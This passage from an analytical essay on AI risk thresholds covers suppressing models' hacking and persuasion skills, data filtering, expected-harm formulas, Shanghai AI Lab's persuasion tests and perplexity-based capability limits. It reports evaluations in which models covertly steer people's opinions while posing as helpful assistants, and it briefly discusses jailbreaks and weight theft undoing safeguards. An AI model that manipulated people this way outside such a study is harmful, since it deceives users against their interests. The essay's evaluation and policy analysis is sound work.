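| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, a test of hacking skill | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Complete exploits of a version of Firefox | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 did no better than its predecessor on the first test and hardly better on the second, although it improved in many other areas. Anthropic reported notable gains in software engineering, and The Decoder reports that the model's score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. Hacking depends heavily on programming skill, so one would normally expect the model to improve at hacking too.

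This is consistent with a successful attempt that did little damage to the rest of the model, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic published no comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the attempt, so nobody outside the company can tell how much hacking or programming skill the attempt removed. The share of partial exploits in the Firefox test also rose from 22.8% to 45.2%. Mythos Preview is more capable overall, so its lead doesn't show what the attempt achieved.

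Alongside suppression, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that blocked high-risk security requests. It also invited security professionals to apply for access with fewer restrictions.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, had no training specifically for cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which attributes the model's skill at them to general improvement. It was still better at hacking than Opus 4.8. It did about as well as Mythos 5 on many general tests but was far worse at exploiting flaws, a gap that Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes partly to "avoiding relevant training".

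Leaving out specialised training may therefore slow the growth of a skill without stopping it. Opus 5 had still improved at finding software flaws, the skill defenders need most, so Anthropic had to use a deployment control to separate helpful uses from harmful ones. It let all users search source code for flaws but continued to block searches of compiled programs, where the source code isn't visible, because attackers do this more often than defenders.

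### What a developer could remove to make a model less persuasive

Filtering works best when a skill depends on specialised facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained with it.

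Persuasion does not depend on a separate body of dangerous facts that a developer could filter out. A model can learn to argue by training on court judgments, letters to newspapers, advertisements, scientific papers and forum quarrels, and a developer that removed all of these would have little text left. Much of a chatbot's persuasiveness seems to come from supplying many relevant facts, which is also what makes it informative.

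Rathi and Radford give two examples of the separation that developers want. A model should help with biology research but not with making bioweapons, and with writing good prose but not with running disinformation campaigns. Their experiment, which removed medicine and kept biology, is much closer to the first example. It gives no evidence that a filter could remove propaganda skills while preserving good prose.

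A narrower filter might target scam scripts, manuals of psychological pressure and archives of propaganda. That could make a model worse at imitating a particular con, but it might also make it worse at warning people about one. The results on toxicity make this a serious concern. However, Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so removing knowledge doesn't always make a model harder to control.

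This kind of filtering would also require someone to decide what counts as propaganda. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers can use filters to suppress information they don't want people to have. Keyword filters can remove particular facts or events, and filters that use AI models can remove whole viewpoints. A filter for biological weapons can also suppress information, but few people would object to losing the instructions. If a government ordered companies to filter "manipulative" political writing, it could easily define the term to cover its opponents' best arguments.

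A more promising option is to avoid training models to be persuasive. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, selecting the replies most likely to change people's minds made a small model about 50% more persuasive. A company can skip this step without making the model much less useful, because the replies are selected for persuasiveness rather than correctness or helpfulness.

But persuasiveness may grow anyway, as hacking skill did in Opus 5. Training a model to give full, well-organised and confident answers probably makes it more persuasive, even if nobody intends that. To stop persuasiveness from rising, a developer might have to weaken some qualities users want. In the UK results, each additional checkable claim is associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. If the claims cause the effect, lowering persuasion by 3 points would mean giving people about ten fewer claims per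 conversation.

None of the filtering, unlearning or modular experiments described here tried to reduce persuasion. The closest evidence on the side effects of reducing it comes from the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, where an instruction to be accurate greatly weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories but not the debunking. The instruction had little apparent downside, but it didn't remove anything from the model.

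Researchers could test whether training can make such a change permanent. They could fine-tune one copy of a model to stop using misleading arguments, leave another unchanged, and compare how well each argues for true and false claims and how clearly each explains a subject. They could then measure how much more fine-tuning it takes to restore the old behaviour. The result would be valuable if the fine-tuned copy were less persuasive only when arguing for false claims. If it became equally less persuasive for true claims, the training would have removed the useful skill along with the harmful one.

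### Protection against theft and the loss to honest users

The best argument for suppression is that it doesn't depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A jailbreak can unlock less, and someone who steals the model has to rebuild the skill instead of just switching off a classifier. For downloadable models, suppression may be the only safeguard with any chance of lasting, even if a determined attacker can eventually undo it.

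Its value depends on who restores the skill. The invented example had 9,900 good users and 100 bad ones, and the model raised everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Suppose thieves have published the weights, so deployment controls no longer work, and that half the bad users restore a suppressed skill while none of the good users bother to:

| Harm per bad success | Net effect without suppression | Net effect with suppression |
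|---|---|---|
| 500 units | −8,020 | −5,000 |
| 50 units | +980 | −500 |

Suppressing a skill imperfectly still helps when its misuse would cause severe harm, but it makes things worse when the harm would be mild, because good users lose the skill and some bad users keep it. Biology skills that could contribute to a catastrophe resemble the severe case, while most persuasion probably resembles the mild one.

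Defenders and doctors can object that this protection makes models less useful to them every day, while theft may never happen. The models that Rathi and Radford filtered most successfully would be useless in a hospital. A protein model that predicts viral mutations poorly is less useful for designing vaccines, and a model that can't write exploits can't show a software company that a flaw is real. Fable 5's biology classifiers also block legitimate research, but Anthropic can lift them for a vetted laboratory, whereas it can't give the laboratory knowledge that the model never learned.

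Two approaches can reduce this loss. GRAM would let a company keep a virology module for trusted users, although a thief who took the whole model would get the module too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights and giving trusted users a database that the model can consult, since filtered models can still use information supplied in their context. A company could store the database separately, so that someone who stole the weights would not also get the database.

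The objection to removing the skill is weaker where defence is slow. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Giving both sides the same skill would favour the attacker. The case for leaving the skill in the model is stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes patch a vulnerability before attackers exploit it.

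Suppressing persuasive skill in one company's models would also achieve little, because a propagandist could switch to a downloadable model that is about as persuasive. The company's own users would have a less informative model.

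## Proposals to set thresholds by expected harm, fixed limits or general capability

If removing persuasive skill has too many drawbacks and measuring it reveals too little, a developer could base its threshold on something else. Some researchers want to limit a model's expected harm. Others want fixed lines that no model may cross without stronger safeguards. OpenAI has proposed limits on a model's overall capability.

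### Attempts, success rates and dollars

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for using expected harm in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They want companies to decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds, because risk is harder to estimate reliably.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues, applies this idea to cybersecurity. The expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is

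expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the damage from each success.

The paper covers ten kinds of attack across five tiers of attacker, from nation states down to low-skilled criminals who send phishing messages in bulk. For each kind, Anterola and colleagues choose values for the current number of attempts, success rate and cost, so that the ten together match an outside estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year. They then estimate how many attempts a new model would add and how many of those would succeed.

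One row of their table covers ransomware attacks on large companies. It starts with 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each. The team assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. It sets their success rate at 60% because Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The added harm is

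0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The ten rows add up to $67.9 billion if the model is available to the public. Anterola and colleagues then adjust that total for other kinds of access:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
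| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, loosely based on California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. By that standard, a company could give the model to vetted users but not to the public. This is an advantage of calculating expected harm, because a capability threshold would treat both releases the same.

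The numbers are weak. Anterola and colleagues describe the adjustments for access as their own uncited estimates. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a ransomware attack gives 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the ransomware figure from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The paper does not resolve this discrepancy. The figure counts only added attempts, so if existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion.

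For these reasons, the team doesn't use the dollar figure to trigger safeguards. It proposes that a company strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. Under the statistical test it suggests, one completed attack would be enough. This is again a capability threshold, and the harm calculation is used to explain why it matters, much as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended.

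### The same calculation for persuasion

About half of the $67.9 billion comes from attacks that work by deceiving people. Phishing accounts for $19.2 billion, and schemes such as posing as a supplier and talking an employee into sending money account for another $15 billion. The method suits this kind of persuasion because every success is a crime with a measurable loss. But the success rates are still guesses. For the schemes other than phishing, the team assumes that 20% of the added attempts would succeed, compared with 17% of attempts now.

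Persuasion about politics or health is much harder to put into the formula. Suppose someone uses chatbots to convince people of a false claim about a medicine. The next table works through the calculation twice, with two sets of guesses:

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added conversations per year | 1 million | 100 million | Assumed |
| People strongly persuaded | 7% | 7% | Measured for conspiracy theories |
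| Share of the effect that lasts | 40% | 40% | Borrowed from political persuasion |
| Persuaded people who act on the belief | 5% | 20% | Assumed |
| Harm when someone acts | $1,000 | $10,000 | Assumed |
| **Expected harm** | **$1.4 million** | **$5.6 billion** | |

The 7% comes from experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4o with its safeguards removed moved that share of people at least 40 points towards a conspiracy theory. The 40% is roughly how much of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month in the UK experiments. That figure may not hold for false medical beliefs.

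The model is equally persuasive in both columns, but the high estimate is 4,000 times the low one, and the two fall on opposite sides of the $1 billion benchmark. Making the model twice as persuasive would only double each total. The result therefore depends mostly on inputs the persuasion trials did not measure: how many people a campaign would reach in conversation, how many would act on what they heard, and how much harm they would do. Reports on real influence campaigns give view counts, which are a poor substitute for any of these.

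Some harms also have no obvious price. Economists can estimate the cost of untreated illness, but a dollar value for a stolen election would be mostly arbitrary. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues could count deaths instead of dollars, but they could not set a threshold because sophisticated attacks are too rare to check the estimates against. Persuasion is common, but there is no agreed way to count or price its harmful successes.

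The most serious problem for persuasion is that the method leaves out benefits. The paper sets the value of AI to defenders at zero and acknowledges that this makes its total an upper bound. This matters less for the cyber result, because even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the two lowest tiers of attacker, about $18 billion would remain, far above the benchmark. For persuasion, leaving out benefits could reverse the answer. In the first row of the earlier invented example, it would turn a net gain of 980 units into a loss of 1,000. The method also would not count the benefit of a health service using the same chatbot to correct the false claim.

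### Yellow lines and red lines

A fixed limit doesn't require a forecast for each model. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed red lines for extreme dangers and yellow lines to warn that a model is approaching them. Shanghai AI Laboratory adopted both in a framework it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Under this framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer must suspend development or release until the risk is low enough.

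Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a yellow line for persuasion at a success rate of 60%. To test models against it, the lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss subjects such as nuclear power, plastic bans and gene editing. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, talked to a model for more than five turns, and rated it again. The model posed as a helpful assistant while trying to move them towards the opposite view. A shift of even one point in that direction counted as a success.

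The lab ran the same test with an AI model, o4-mini, in place of the human participants. These are some of the results:

| Model | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Of the ten models tested on people, only Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded the threshold. The lab nevertheless placed most models in the yellow zone, partly because eight of ten exceeded 60% when the listener was an AI model, o4-mini. That result is weak evidence of a risk to people, because GPT-4o persuaded the AI listener about twice as often as it persuaded humans, and the lab itself warns against using AI listeners as direct substitutes for people.

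The newer results have the same weakness. In a February 2026 update with the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models, but only on AI listeners. The models changed the listener's attitude in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations. In a second test, they got the listener to vote as intended 65.3% to 94.4% of the time. By the 2025 standard, all ten would be in the yellow zone, which gives a developer little help in deciding which models need more protection. The two tests also ranked the models differently. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 scored lowest in the first and highest in the second.

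The update also describes a way to protect AI listeners. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained two small models on records of how people resist persuasion, then rewarded them for keeping positions they held strongly. The average change in the smaller model's opinion fell by 62%. This could help protect AI agents from scams, but it doesn't protect people. Resistance to persuasion is also direction-neutral, like persuasion itself. The training may make agents ignore good arguments, because the reward depends on keeping an opinion, whether or not it is correct.

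### Would an honest model cross the line?

A very persuasive but honest model could easily cross the 60% threshold. The lab defines the risk partly as unfair or hidden influence against a person's interests, but its score measures only whether opinions changed. Most of the nine subjects are policy questions on which reasonable people disagree. A model that changed people's minds about nuclear power with accurate evidence would score as highly as one that frightened them with invented accidents.

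An honest model might score low because it refused to hide its goal. The test would then measure willingness as well as skill, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the conspiracy experiments. That would be useful, but the score wouldn't show whether unwillingness or lack of skill had kept the model below the threshold.

The red line is more precise because it concerns severe or autonomous mass manipulation, which seems to exclude honest argument. But the lab acknowledges that its test of one short session can't show whether a model has crossed this line. It recommends longer trials with many AI agents and real deployments, which would be more like a real campaign. A realistic trial of mass manipulation would be hard to run ethically, though.

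Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and colleagues at UC Berkeley also group persuasion with manipulation in their proposal for fixed limits, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as one of eight risk categories. They advise policymakers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data on AI risks are limited. This is sensible when a rough limit would mostly catch dangerous models, but a rough limit on persuasive skill would also catch the most useful ones. A threshold in this category therefore needs a separate test of honesty or method.

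The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes discussions of red lines for large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety. Participants showed notable support for these ideas but did not reach full consensus. The dangers the report describes include influencing large populations through "persuasion, deception, or personalized targeting", which could cover an honest public health campaign. It also notes that children are more susceptible to sustained influence. A limit based on audience might be easier to defend than one based on skill, because a company could restrict persuasive chatbots for children without deciding how persuasive a model for adults may be.

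### Limits on how capable a model is overall

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

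To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. A better model that always gives it one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Because lower scores are better, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going below the limit.

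With this approach, companies don't have to list every dangerous skill or decide whether each one is mostly harmful. Perplexity is also cheap to measure and requires no volunteers. A limit on it might slow the growth of persuasive ability along with other capabilities, giving society more time to adapt.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. This can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

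The evidence on persuasion supports Kaplan's first objection. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a separate system choose among a small model's replies, the chatbot became more persuasive, but the model's perplexity stayed the same because the model itself hadn't changed. A company could therefore make its chatbot considerably more persuasive while staying within a perplexity limit.

In the tests on people, Shanghai AI Lab found that models with higher general scores tended to be more persuasive. The relationship was much less consistent in the 2026 voting test, where Seed-OSS, a downloadable model with 36 billion parameters, succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for GPT-5.2. A limit on general capability would therefore be a poor replacement for a persuasion test, and it would restrict honest uses as much as harmful ones.

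*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes another general measure for models that automate AI research. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times faster than their past trend for at least three months. The paper measures improvement with an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview 134 days later. That is about 43.6 points a year, or about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so it did not cross the threshold.

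This measure is relevant to one argument for relying on monitoring, though it can't show whether a model is too persuasive. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both expect society to have time to respond to manipulation. If models improve several times faster than before, society will have less time, even if each campaign still takes months to build an audience.

### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

Critics of the companies' frameworks complain that words such as "significant" and "severe" are too open to interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised xAI for leaving persuasion out of an earlier version of its framework without explaining why. xAI has since added manipulation, but its June 2026 framework does not quantify "high manipulative capabilities" or "large scale harm".

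One of Anthropic's biological weapons thresholds shows how much wording can matter. It applies to models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that many models already met this description if it was read literally. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal wording didn't match the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text.

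A critic could see this as a company excusing itself from its own rule. Developers can reply that judgement prevented a badly worded rule from producing the wrong answer, and that numerical thresholds can produce wrong answers too. For example, all the models Shanghai AI Laboratory tested on hazardous biological knowledge beat the human expert score of 60.5%, including one with only 7 billion parameters that scored 73.5%. But the lab also cites studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet. A company that had set its threshold at the expert score would have had to restrict small models that probably added little danger.

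Numbers can also look more precise than the tests behind them. Anthropic had set a twofold improvement in a trial with biology experts as a warning sign in advance. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, both just below that threshold. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so they can't show that the true improvement was below 2. Treating 1.97 as safe and 2.03 as dangerous would make no sense. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some of the most severe risks.

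These are good reasons to let experts overrule a number, but weak reasons not to have one. Outsiders could hold xAI to its published limit on dishonesty, which they can't do with a threshold stated only in words. A company could publish a number for persuasion, fix the instructions, comparison group and sample size before testing, and publicly explain any decision to overrule the result. It would still have to justify the number it chose. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 60%, for example, has no stated connection to any amount of harm.
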